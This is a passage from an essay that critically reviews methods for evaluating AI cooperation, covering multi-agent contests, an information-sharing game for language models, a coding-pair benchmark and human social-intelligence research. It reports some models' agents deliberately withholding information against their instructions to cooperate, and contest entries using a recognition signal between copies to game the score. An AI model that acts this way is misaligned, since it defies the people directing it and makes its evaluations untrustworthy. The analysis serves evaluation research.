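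The survey also describes a language model that improved at a bargaining game through self-play and then did better with people, both as a partner and as an opponent. Training a model with copies of itself doesn't always produce habits that fail with others, but only a test with others can show whether it did.

### The Melting Pot contest

The 2023 Melting Pot contest was a large attempt to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Each test, or *scenario*, combined a *substrate* (the physical part of the game, including the map, objects and rules) with a background population of agents. Teams could train on the substrates as much as they liked but didn't encounter the final test's background agents beforehand. The organisers wanted those agents to be the only new element, so they assumed familiarity with the substrate.

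Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the four substrates:

- **Clean Up** (7 players): players collect apples, but someone has to spend time cleaning a river. Others can take the apples without helping.
- **Allelopathic Harvest** (16 players): players plant and eat berries, and a group may have a convention about which colour to plant.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix** (8 players): players collect resources that determine whether they cooperate or defect when they meet someone.
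- **Territory: Rooms** (9 players): players claim walls as territory and can remove each other from the game.

To build a background agent, the designers first decided how it should behave, then trained it with rewards for particular events. For more complex behaviour, they used a short script to switch between the skills the agent had learned. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleaned only when others were cleaning. Before using an agent, they watched it play 10 to 30 games to check that it behaved as intended.

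In *resident* scenarios, the evaluated agents were the majority and had to cope with a few background agents as newcomers. In *visitor* scenarios, they were the minority and had to fit in with the background agents, for instance with a group that planted only green berries. Teams didn't know in advance how many copies of their agents would take part.

Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, with up to three entries each. The organisers ran most entries 80 times on each of 51 held-out scenarios. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 1 matched the best of the organisers' earlier baselines. Eight teams scored above 1.

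The winning team used no learning. It wrote separate rules for each substrate and improved them by watching the agents play. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a background agent and tried to attack it. In one recorded game, two evaluated agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

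This signal undermined the test of playing with unfamiliar partners. Whenever several copies of the evaluated agent were present, they could identify each other, cooperate and treat everyone else as an opponent. Part of the score then measured coordination between copies, which the contest was meant to avoid.

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the score counted only the evaluated agents' rewards. High-scoring teams could therefore leave the background agents with low rewards, and often did, especially if the teams used hand-written rules. The organisers concluded that they should also have measured the effect on the background agents.

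They also found that the top two teams did extremely well on a few substrates and badly on others. Ranking teams separately on each substrate would have penalised this unevenness. The held-out scenarios may also have been too similar to the 22 that teams practised on.

### What the ability profiles add

Tešić and colleagues used a measurement layout to infer the entries' social abilities from their results and the labelled demands of each scenario. The organisers had marked each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, as present or absent in each of the 51 scenarios.

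Only seven labels remained in the analysis. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism were present in exactly the same scenarios, so the data couldn't distinguish them, and the researchers kept only time pressure. For the same reason, they kept teaching and dropped sanctioning. They then dropped six more labels because scores weren't lower when those demands were present. The other five labels they kept were reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, being a visitor, and behaving well towards newcomers.

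For each entry, the layout estimates seven abilities and a *base chance*, which is meant to show how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of seven numbers, one for each label. Each number is the corresponding ability if the demand is present, or the base chance if it is absent.

For most entries, the layout predicted scores more accurately than the entry's average score did. So did three assessors, which don't estimate abilities. The two most flexible assessors were slightly more accurate than the layout. All the methods predicted poorly for several entries, so the researchers interpreted only profiles where the layout explained more than 25% of the variation in scores. Even in those profiles, the layout can leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

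Trivedi and colleagues reported figures for an earlier layout, which also took the substrates into account. Across eight entries, predicting each entry's average gave a mean squared error of 0.042. The layout reduced this by about 40%, to 0.025, and an assessor reduced it by about 70%, to 0.012. The comparison somewhat favours the assessor, because it learned from all eight entries together while the layout used only one at a time.

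The later analysis tested an easier kind of prediction. For most entries, Tešić and colleagues had 16 scores per scenario, each an average of five runs, and used 653 of the 816 scores to fit the layout. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have contributed scores to both the fitting and the test. Good accuracy on such a test doesn't show that the layout could predict results with background agents absent from the fitting data.

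The profiles did not show that better scores came from better social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and behaving well towards newcomers. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they tended to do well where the labelled demands were absent. Based on this and the hard-coded entry's win, the researchers suggested that leading teams gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't required.

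That explanation is plausible, but the base chance is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so the base chance appears several times in nearly every prediction. An entry with high scores overall will almost inevitably get a high base chance, even if it does equally well with and without the demands. A scenario with none of the seven labels may also still have required cooperation, since the researchers had dropped other labels.

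The estimates for the top-scoring entry show how to read a profile:

| Labelled demand in the scenario | Calculation | Predicted score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837⁷ | 0.29 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 | 0.14 |
| Visitor only | 0.837⁶ × 0.974 | 0.33 |

Although the entry's base chance is 0.837, the layout predicts that it would get 29% of the possible score in a scenario without demands, not 84%. Being a visitor is supposed to make a scenario harder, but in the last row it raises the predicted score, so the label doesn't work as a demand for this entry.

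The way the researchers selected labels may also have hidden some abilities. If most of the entries handled a demand well, that demand wouldn't lower their scores, and the analysis would drop its label. The seven remaining labels are therefore more likely to represent what was difficult for the entries than everything cooperation requires. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sparse and partly redundant, and recommend that future contests use better ones.

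The layout also leaves out the substrates because there was too little data, although the leading teams' results varied greatly between substrates. An entry that plays one substrate badly will seem to lack the social abilities that substrate's scenarios require. For example, the top-scoring entry was among the worst in the prisoner's dilemma substrate, where reciprocity matters, so its low reciprocity estimate of 0.416 might reflect generally weak play in that game rather than a lack of reciprocity. A tester could separate these explanations by keeping the substrate and the number of players the same and replacing partners that reciprocate with partners that don't.

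## Separating cooperation from competence by automating part of the task

When a group of agents does badly, its members may be unwilling to help each other or unable to do the work. A tester can try to find out which by having software take over one side of the exchange. The software can request help on the agents' behalf, to test whether they give it, or provide the help, to test whether they ask for it and use it. This is the group version of supplying an ability in a single-agent task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight language models this way.

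### A game in which helping is free

Ten agents play for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks that each require four specific pieces. A public directory shows which agents hold each piece. On its turn, an agent can take any number of actions: asking others for pieces, sending pieces it holds, and submitting any task for which it has all four. An agent keeps its own copy of any piece it sends.

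An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping, but its instructions are to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate. An agent that follows these instructions should send whatever anyone asks for, while an agent that cares only about its own revenue has no reason either to send or to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this the *instruction–utility gap*. They made helping free so that its cost could not explain a refusal.

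The target here is the agents' willingness to share. Working out what to ask for, and submitting tasks correctly, are auxiliary demands.

The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, send everything that anyone requests, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so in 20 rounds ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks. A program that follows this policy averaged 204, slightly above the estimate, because the pieces spread and agents later in the game already hold some of what they need. The researchers use 204 as the *perfect-play ceiling* and express every score as a percentage of it.

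### Automatic requests and automatic answers

In the baseline condition, the agents do everything themselves. In the second condition, software requests every missing piece from the listed holders in every round, and the agents decide whether to send it. In the third, the agents write the requests and the software answers each one truthfully. All ten agents in a run were copies of the same model. The scores are averages over five runs:

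| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

These models all date from 2025, so the numbers are more useful for judging the method than for judging current systems.

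The baseline alone would have hidden some large differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly in the baseline, but its score nearly tripled when software made the requests and didn't improve when software answered them, because its agents were willing to share information but bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software answered the requests and very badly when software made them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can do the work but withhold information from each other.

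The high scores with automatic requests are solid evidence that the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents shared nearly everything that mattered, because a group can't reach 99% of the ceiling if its members keep many pieces to themselves. The low scores are much harder to interpret.

### A score that should not have fallen

The o3-mini group reached 50.4% of the ceiling when its agents had to write their own requests, and 17.2% when software wrote them. Automatic requests leave the agents with less to do, so if they had kept sending and submitting as before, their score shouldn't have dropped by two thirds. GPT-5-mini's score also fell, by half. o3's score fell slightly, well within the variation between runs.

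The paper's appendix gives two further measures for these models. The *response rate* is the number of truthful answers as a percentage of requests. The *submission rate* is the share of tasks that an agent submitted once it held all four pieces. Each cell gives the baseline first and the condition with automatic requests second:

| Model | Score | Response rate | Submission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
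| o3-mini | 50.4% → 17.2% | 94.6% → 76.5% | 95.4% → 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% → 18.6% | 45.4% → 65.0% | 95.1% → 70.5% |
| o3 | 16.9% → 15.2% | 60.1% → 61.7% | 44.6% → 42.6% |

The last column shows that with automatic requests, the o3-mini agents failed to submit 39% of the tasks for which they already had everything they needed. No other agent's refusal to share can explain that, so it contradicts Yadav and colleagues' claim that any shortfall in this condition comes from withholding pieces, delaying them or altering their values. The o3-mini agents know how to submit, because with automatic answers they submitted every task that was ready.

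Missed submissions account for only part of the fall. Dividing 17.2% by 0.607 suggests that the group would have scored about 28% if it had submitted everything it could, which is far below 50.4%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the lower response rate. A task needs four pieces, so a small drop in the response rate can greatly reduce the chance of getting them all. If all four have to come from other agents, the whole set arrives 80% of the time when each piece has a 94.6% chance of arriving, but only 34% of the time when each has a 76.5% chance. This calculation overstates the effect because an agent can ask again. o3-mini's agents scored 17.2% even though they answered about three quarters of requests.

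For GPT-5-mini, the withholding explanation fits even less well. Its response rate rose by 20 points while its score halved.

The response rate is a poor measure of willingness. It includes pieces that agents send without being asked, so it can exceed 100%, and a rate of 95% may hide some refusals. It can also understate how helpful a group is, because an agent that asks three holders for the same piece needs only one answer. With more explicit instructions, the DeepSeek-R1 group reached 82% of the ceiling with a response rate of 57%. The appendix also lists a second baseline response rate for o3-mini, 70.5%, next to the same number of completed tasks. If 70.5% is the correct baseline, o3-mini's agents didn't become less responsive when the requests became automatic.

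### What else the automation changed

Making requests automatic was meant to remove one demand and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Subtraction relies on the same assumption, which causes problems there. Automatic requests probably changed the task in several ways.

The most obvious change is in the number of requests. At the start, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces it needs, so the software sends about 70 requests per round. The software asks every holder of a missing piece, while a model that writes its own requests may ask one at a time. The number of holders also grows as copies spread, and the software asks again each round for anything still missing. Agents that fall behind therefore face a growing number of requests and have to find their own finished tasks among them.

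Multiplying the average number of messages per task by the number of tasks gives about 450 messages per run for o3-mini in the baseline and about 820 with automatic requests. This increase doesn't look much like a simple refusal to help, whether or not the second figure includes the software's requests. If it does, the agents had much more to read, and if it doesn't, they were sending more messages than before while completing a third as many tasks.

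Agents may also lose track of requests they didn't write. In the baseline, an agent sees a list of its requests and its own notes from earlier rounds. If software makes the requests, the agent may not notice that the last piece of a task has arrived, which would explain the missed submissions.

Finally, the automatic requests include no offer in return. GPT-5-mini's agents often proposed swaps, and may have been more willing to send a piece as part of a deal they had arranged themselves. If so, their low score does reflect a lack of unconditional cooperation, but the automation also removed the bargaining that had led them to share in the baseline.

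The experiment can't separate these explanations. In one of the paper's extra tests, which doubles the number of agents to 20, o3-mini's submission rate falls only slightly, from 51.4% to 46.8%, when both rates are calculated as completed tasks divided by the theoretical maximum (187 out of 400 for the 20-agent group). The apparent drop from 95.4% to 46.8%, which suggests that models collapse under a heavier load, compares two different measures. The response rates in the same test don't help separate the explanations either. For all eight models and the perfect-play program, the rate with 20 agents is 85% of the rate with ten, to within rounding. Nine independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree so exactly.

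### What the agents wrote and what made them share

Yadav and colleagues have other evidence that some agents withheld information on purpose. In every round, each agent had to write down its "private thoughts", which the other agents couldn't see. The researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first.

Such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that it would "await replies before sending any information", and another wrote of later using a piece as a bargaining chip.

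For o3-mini, the figure was 0.1%, and its rate was still the lowest of the eight models when the researchers added vaguer phrases about waiting for others. Yet the o3-mini groups in this analysis completed only 27 tasks on average, so they failed while almost never writing about withholding. According to the paper, the notes confirm that the models it classes as unwilling to cooperate made deliberate choices. That is reasonable for o3, but the notes suggest the opposite for o3-mini.

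Such notes are imperfect evidence. The instructions told agents to explain their strategy in them, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may be rationalising a choice instead of revealing its actual reasoning. A word search also can't distinguish an agent that seeks leverage from one that mentions it in passing.

The researchers then tried to improve cooperation in three ways. They gave the agents the best policy in plain words, paid them $1,000 for each piece they sent, or hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes. The table shows the change in completed tasks:

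| Model | Plain policy | Payment | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |

A payment gives a self-interested agent a reason to share but doesn't teach it how to do the task. With payment, the number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100, which supports the view that it had been holding back. For o3-mini, payment helped least of the three.

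GPT-5-mini's result is ambiguous. It gained most from the plain policy, and the researchers treat it as a model that lacked competence when they discuss this gain, although the earlier experiment had grouped GPT-5-mini with the models that lacked willingness. The gain could fit either explanation, because the policy both explains how to request and submit and instructs agents to send what others ask for.

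Taken together, the evidence of deliberate withholding is fairly strong for o3, mixed for GPT-5-mini and weak for o3-mini.

The paper's title refers to another result, that more capable models didn't cooperate better. The correlation between the models' baseline scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model answers better, was only 0.16. But with eight models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.61 to 0.78, so a strong relationship in either direction is possible. Baseline scores also mix willingness with competence, which is the problem the experiment was designed to solve.

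### Ten copies of one model

Self-play can make a model that cooperates conditionally look unwilling to help. Suppose a model sends information only to agents that have already sent it something. Ten copies will wait for each other forever and complete almost nothing. The same policy looks helpful when one copy joins nine agents that always share, because the copy soon receives what it needs and starts sending too.

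A cleaner version of the experiment would place one evaluated agent among nine copies of the perfect-play program. The copies would make sensible requests and answer every request they received, so only the evaluated agent could leave a request unanswered. The tester could count unanswered requests directly instead of inferring them from the number of completed tasks.

The tester could also have software submit tasks as soon as they are ready, which would rule out missed submissions as the cause of a low score with automatic requests. To test whether the volume of requests lowers the score, the tester could have the software ask only one holder for each piece, or replay the requests that the model's agents wrote in the baseline. If o3-mini's score recovered, the volume of requests would be the likely cause of the low score.

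### Two coding agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied cooperation in more realistic work. Its 652 programming tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same program. The features are compatible but affect overlapping parts of the code.

In the *Solo* condition, one agent adds both features. In the *Coop* condition, two copies of the same model add one feature each. Each agent works on a separate copy of the program, sees only the description of its own feature, and can message its partner at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the result. A third condition is the same as Coop but without messages.

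| Model | Solo | Coop | Coop without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The paper puts the loss from working in pairs at 30% in one place, about 50% for the leading models in another, and 41% in a third, where each level of difficulty has equal weight. If every attempt counts equally, the loss is 46%, since the pairs solved 558 tasks and the single agents solved 1,039.

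Sending messages made no significant difference to the agents' success, although some models spent up to 20% of their actions on it. Khatua and colleagues found that agents mostly discussed where to make changes and neglected what the changes should do. In one task, two agents had to add different options to the same function. They exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, nearly all about line numbers, and never agreed on how the options should behave.

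The instructions may have encouraged this. They told agents to prevent merge conflicts, specify exact files and line numbers, and divide each file into sections. They also required a final status update, and the researchers later criticised the agents for sending repetitive updates.

The messages helped with the problem that the instructions emphasised. Under an ordinary merge, GPT-5's success rate was 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without. When an ordinary merge wasn't enough, the researchers tried software that kept both agents' lines, and then a small language model trained to resolve simple conflicts. These steps raised both rates to 27.9%. The software had done the coordinating for the pairs that couldn't talk, so the final score no longer showed any benefit from talking. The researchers sensibly wanted to avoid penalising agents for trivial formatting differences, but the automation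 also removed some of the behaviour they were trying to measure.

### Other reasons for the loss

In the Stanford HAI article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Diyi Yang, the benchmark's senior author, says the results show that social intelligence, rather than coding skill, is the key bottleneck.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read the records of 50 failed Coop runs and gave each a cause:

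- **Expectation (42%):** an agent carried on as if its partner weren't doing what it had said it would do.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents failed to exchange information or answer each other's questions.

These categories add up to 100% without including ordinary programming mistakes. Yet even the best model failed more than half of the tasks when it worked alone. Across the five models, the pairs failed 2,702 times. Since the single agents succeeded 1,039 times, at least 1,663 of those failures, or 62%, were on tasks that the same model had also failed alone. The pairs might have failed many of these tasks however well they cooperated. The researchers separated programming errors from coordination errors when they labelled the visible symptoms of failure, but the percentages above don't show how often coordination was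 the main problem.

Besides the need to cooperate, the two conditions also differ in whether agents can test the combined program. A single agent can run the program with both features in place and fix whatever breaks. In the Coop condition, neither agent sees the merged program, so an easily fixed mistake can fail the whole task. Human programmers who work separately can usually test the result after a merge. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, but they didn't test human pairs on these tasks under the same restrictions.

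In an extra experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would occur even if the agents had no trouble cooperating, because each additional agent adds a feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so something about combining the agents' work caused extra failures. Poor communication could explain them, but so could a merge that gets harder with each additional set of changes.

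A matched control would help separate these causes. One agent could read both descriptions but write the two features on separate copies of the program, without testing them together. Software would then merge the copies as before. This agent has no partner to misunderstand, so if it did as badly as the pairs, the separate copies and the merge would explain the loss. If it did as well as the ordinary single agent, having a partner would have to be part of the explanation.

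Even then, the partner's effect might not be purely social, because each agent in a pair also lacks the other's feature description. The tester could give both descriptions to both agents and compare the results again. The tester could also let one agent in each pair test and repair the merged program at the end. A large improvement from this change would suggest that many of the failures came from a benchmark rule that ordinary software teams could change.

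## What an isolated test leaves out

The methods described so far all remove something from a test or adjust the score for it. A tester who removes too much may measure a narrower ability than intended. Even a test that isolates the right ability may not predict how a system performs when it needs several abilities at once.

### Bare games and fixed strategies

Suppose a tester strips the negotiation game down to a single offer. The player has 100 coins and offers some of them to an opponent, who accepts any offer that meets a minimum. If the opponent refuses, the player gets nothing. The game needs almost no reading or memory, so its specificity is high. But if the minimum is always 30, a program that always offers 30 keeps 70 coins every time, which is the most that even a skilled negotiator could keep.

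Now suppose an opponent's minimum is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50 or 70:

| Fixed offer | Opponents who accept | Average coins kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 22.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 35 |
| 50 | 75% | 37.5 |
| 70 | 100% | 30 |

A player who always makes the best fixed offer now keeps 37.5 coins on average, while one who could work out each opponent's minimum would keep 60. But the player needs some way to work out the minimum. The tester could let the player meet the same opponent several times, which requires memory, or let the opponent send messages, which requires reading. Either change would let a skilled player beat the fixed offer, but it would also add a new auxiliary demand.

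Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rejected matching pennies partly for this reason. They compare such specialised programs to animals that have adapted to hunting one species, and they recommend a mix of background agents that includes random agents, agents that learn, and people.

The number of trials needed for a given coverage also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary, as Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A game with five features and four settings for each has 1,024 versions, and one with ten such features has more than a million. A tester can run only a sample of that many, and a system may fail on versions outside the sample.

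### When abilities interfere with each other

Suppose a tester measures reading and negotiating separately in two new systems, C and D. The table shows how often they win:

| | Lenient opponent | Tough opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the contract | C 100%, D 100% | C 80%, D 80% |
| Full contract | C 80%, D 80% | C 64%, D 30% |

The two systems have identical scores on the three easier versions. The product model predicts that both should win 64% of the hardest games, and without interference neither could fall below 60%. D's 30% must therefore come from a problem that occurs only when it has to use both abilities at once, and its separate scores showed no sign of that problem.

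One ability can also make another more effective. A full contract contains more clauses to trade than a summary does, so a skilled negotiator might win more often with the full text.

Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, looked for interference in 61 open language models with up to 141 billion parameters. Experts wrote 260 questions by hand, 180 of which form the main test. Each question requires a choice based on common sense, followed by a single arithmetic operation. In one example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet. The model has to say how many items that is. (The answer is 5.)

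The researchers also split every question in two. The first part leaves out the numbers and asks which items go into the cabinet. The second names the electrical items and asks only how many there are. A language model judged the answers to the first part and agreed with a human expert on 94% of a sample of 200.

In a representative group of 16 models, the average model got both parts right separately for 80% of the questions but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. Here are four of the 61 models, along with 45 people who had no special training:

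| | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Both right separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 14B | 89.4% | 83.9% | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 89.4% | 86.1% | 77.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

SimpleRL 14B and OLMo 2 32B are real counterparts of systems C and D. Their separate scores are almost the same, but they differ by 22 percentage points on the combined questions. Among 61 models, a few such pairs could occur by chance, but this pair also differed by 17 points on the 80 questions outside the main test.

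People did slightly better on the combined questions than results on the separate parts would predict. But different people answered the two parts of each question, so the figure for "both right" combines two people's mistakes.

The gap almost disappeared on two older benchmarks where both steps of a question are of the same kind. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the gap was less than one point. On Bamboogle, where both steps require factual knowledge, models got both parts right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52% of the time. Separate scores can predict combined performance well, but the tester has to try some combinations to find out when they do.

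Part of the gap in AgentCoMa may come from numbers in the combined question that are irrelevant to the choice. When Alazraki and colleagues added those numbers to the first part, the 16 models' average accuracy on it fell from about 88% to 81%, which could explain roughly a quarter of the gap. Accuracy fell more for smaller models, with a drop of 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

A split question such as "Which items go into the cabinet?" also makes it explicit that the model has to choose, whereas in the combined question the model has to notice this itself. Noticing may be a third ability that neither part measures. But when the researchers prompted the models to break each question into follow-up questions, the average gap shrank only from 29 points to 27, so the need to notice is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

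Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the models treat the combined question as pure arithmetic. In two small models, they identified the neurons that contributed most to the correct answer. The neurons for the combined question overlapped far more with those for the arithmetic part (39% in one model and 54% in the other) than with those for the choice (3% and 10%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the combined question and the arithmetic part have the same answer and nearly the same wording, so they would probably share many neurons even in a model that combined the two steps perfectly.

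Separate scores may be just as poor a guide when several models work together. *Compositional RL* (2026) compares models' solo scores with their performance in combination with other models. For the three pools of larger or more capable models, it finds no significant correlation in any of nine comparisons. The highest correlation it reports for the other pools is 0.29, in a group of narrowly specialised models, and the paper suggests that solo strength matters slightly more when the models train together. A correlation may still exist where the paper finds no significant one, especially among models of similar strength, but it would be unwise to pick team members by their solo scores.

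### Parts of the target ability

A tester might want to remove some abilities that are part of what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a price and a delivery date. Winning completely on the date is worth 70 points to the buyer, and winning completely on the price is worth 30. For the seller, the values are reversed. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the buyer wins on the date and the seller wins on the price, each gets 70.

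To find the better deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about. They can use language to tell each other, or use memory to track which offers the other side resists over several rounds. If the tester removes both language and memory, the test becomes much like the single offer of coins. Even an excellent negotiator can only guess, and a program that splits everything evenly will look just as good.

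But some uses of language are not part of negotiation. Someone who negotiates through an interpreter is still negotiating, so speaking the opponent's language is an auxiliary demand. If the interpreter also decided which preferences to reveal, the interpreter would be doing some of the negotiating. For any ability, a tester can ask whether the system would still be doing what the test is named after if someone else supplied that ability.

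Whether a supporting ability such as memory counts as part of the target may depend on how much of it the task needs. In a test of bargaining, the tester can count memory for the offers in one negotiation as part of the target, because remembering the last five offers is hard to separate from bargaining. The tester can treat memory for anything beyond that, such as clause 212 of a contract, as an auxiliary demand.

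*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends interactive tests only where interaction is "constitutive of the capability claim". It counts a test as interactive if the system acts on something outside itself, its actions affect what it meets next, and that effect matters for judging it. A conversation isn't interactive if the tester wrote every reply in advance, even if it has several turns. Scripting the opponent's replies in a negotiation test would make the test easy to repeat, but the replies wouldn't depend on the system's offers, so the test would leave out most of the ability to negotiate.

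Xuan and colleagues also argue that how a system succeeds can be part of the ability. An agent that gets what it wants by confusing its partner has not shown the same competence as one that coordinates openly. If the tester's idea of negotiation excludes deception, the test has to do more than count profitable deals.

Testers can avoid some disputes like the one over the Tower of Hanoi by deciding, before they see the results, which abilities belong to the target.

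### Social and general intelligence in people

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether social ability is separate from general intelligence or just general intelligence applied to people. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people, and distinguished it from abstract and mechanical intelligence.

*Quantifying social performance* reports that within two decades, researchers had largely given up on measuring social intelligence because of threats to construct validity. Many early tests were verbal, and according to *Quants and poets*, researchers who used them struggled to show that the tests measured anything distinct from general intelligence. A written question about a social situation also requires reading and verbal reasoning, as a story problem in arithmetic does.

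By the 1960s, Lee Cronbach, who had helped develop the idea of construct validity, described research on social intelligence as "fruitless". *Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted* recounts that David Wechsler's view prevailed, which was that social intelligence is simply cognitive intelligence applied to social situations.

Research revived in the 1980s and later produced tests of *emotional intelligence*, the ability to recognise and reason about emotions. Some used pictures instead of words, and these proved statistically distinct from general intelligence.

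*Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) combines 2,322 correlations from 87 studies with a total of 24,627 participants, and divides the tests into three groups. People-centred tests measure social, emotional or personal intelligence (the ability to reason about personalities). Thing-centred tests involve numbers, shapes or abstract patterns. Mixed tests cover abilities that apply to both, such as vocabulary and reading.

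| Pair of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people-centred tests | 0.43 |
| People-centred and mixed | 0.36 |
| People-centred and thing-centred | 0.29 |
| Two thing-centred tests | 0.74 |

People-centred tests correlate more strongly with each other than with thing-centred tests, and the difference is statistically significant. This is evidence that abilities concerned with people form a partly separate group.

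The results for social intelligence are much less convincing. Tests of it correlated only 0.33 with each other and 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence. They correlated about as highly with thing-centred tests, at 0.22 to 0.30. A low correlation with spatial tests is therefore poor evidence that anyone has isolated social ability, because tests that all measured different things would have low correlations too. Social intelligence correlated 0.78 with reading and writing, which fits the old suspicion about verbal ability, but this is the only such result available.

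Bryan and Mayer also adjusted the correlations for random error, dividing each by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For tests with reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes about 0.28. The social intelligence tests had an average reliability of 0.63, but some were as low as 0.10. At that level the adjustment is very large, and a small error in the reliability greatly changes the adjusted correlation.

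If people-centred tests measure a distinct ability, they should also predict some things that other tests miss. Bryan and Mayer cite studies in which personal intelligence predicted performance in people-centred college courses, beyond what verbal, spatial and quantitative ability predicted, but didn't do so for science and engineering courses. This fits the expected pattern, but Bryan and Mayer caution that adding any reliable test can improve a prediction, even if the test measures nothing new.

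*Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes social intelligence as widely acknowledged to be separable since Thorndike, which is too strong given this history. There is good evidence that people-centred abilities form a distinct group, but little evidence that "social intelligence" is a single ability within it.

Even a settled answer for people might not apply to machines. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped the results of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and found that some assumed correlations between human abilities are absent in language models. Some of the groupings also appeared or disappeared as models grew. Burden illustrates a test that doesn't transfer with a dog taking a written intelligence test. The dog would score zero because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

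### Which test suits which decision

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction, and a whole-task test often predicts best when the future task is already known. Suppose a company wants a system to negotiate over long contracts, and in a test made up of such negotiation games, System B wins 54% and System A wins 45%. If the test resembles the company's real negotiations, the company should choose B, even though A is the better negotiator, and it doesn't need to know why B wins. Calculating the result from separate ability scores would only add a risk of error, since abilities can interfere with each other, as they did in AgentCoMa.

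But the whole-task score stops being useful when the task changes. If the company later buys software that summarises contracts accurately, A should win 90% of the time and B 60%. The company could have predicted this from separate measurements of reading and negotiating, but not from the scores on long contracts. Burden calls such separate measurements *capability-oriented*. They would also show A's developers that its reading needs improvement.

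The table matches some common decisions with tests:

| Decision | Suitable test | What to establish about other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a system for a known task | The whole task, under realistic conditions | That the tools, memory and other agents resemble those in actual use |
| What to improve after a failure | Isolated tests, matched controls and the combined task | Whether each ability works alone, and whether they interfere |
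| Whether an ability will transfer to a new setting | Isolated tests over a range of difficulty, plus a few combinations | Which auxiliary demands the new setting adds |
| Whether a system lacks a dangerous ability | Tasks with as many auxiliary demands as possible removed or supplied | That no remaining demand could explain the failure |

In the last case, a failure on an ordinary whole-task test could be falsely reassuring. The system might fail because it can't operate one tool, which someone could fix in an afternoon. But success with help doesn't show that the system could succeed without it.

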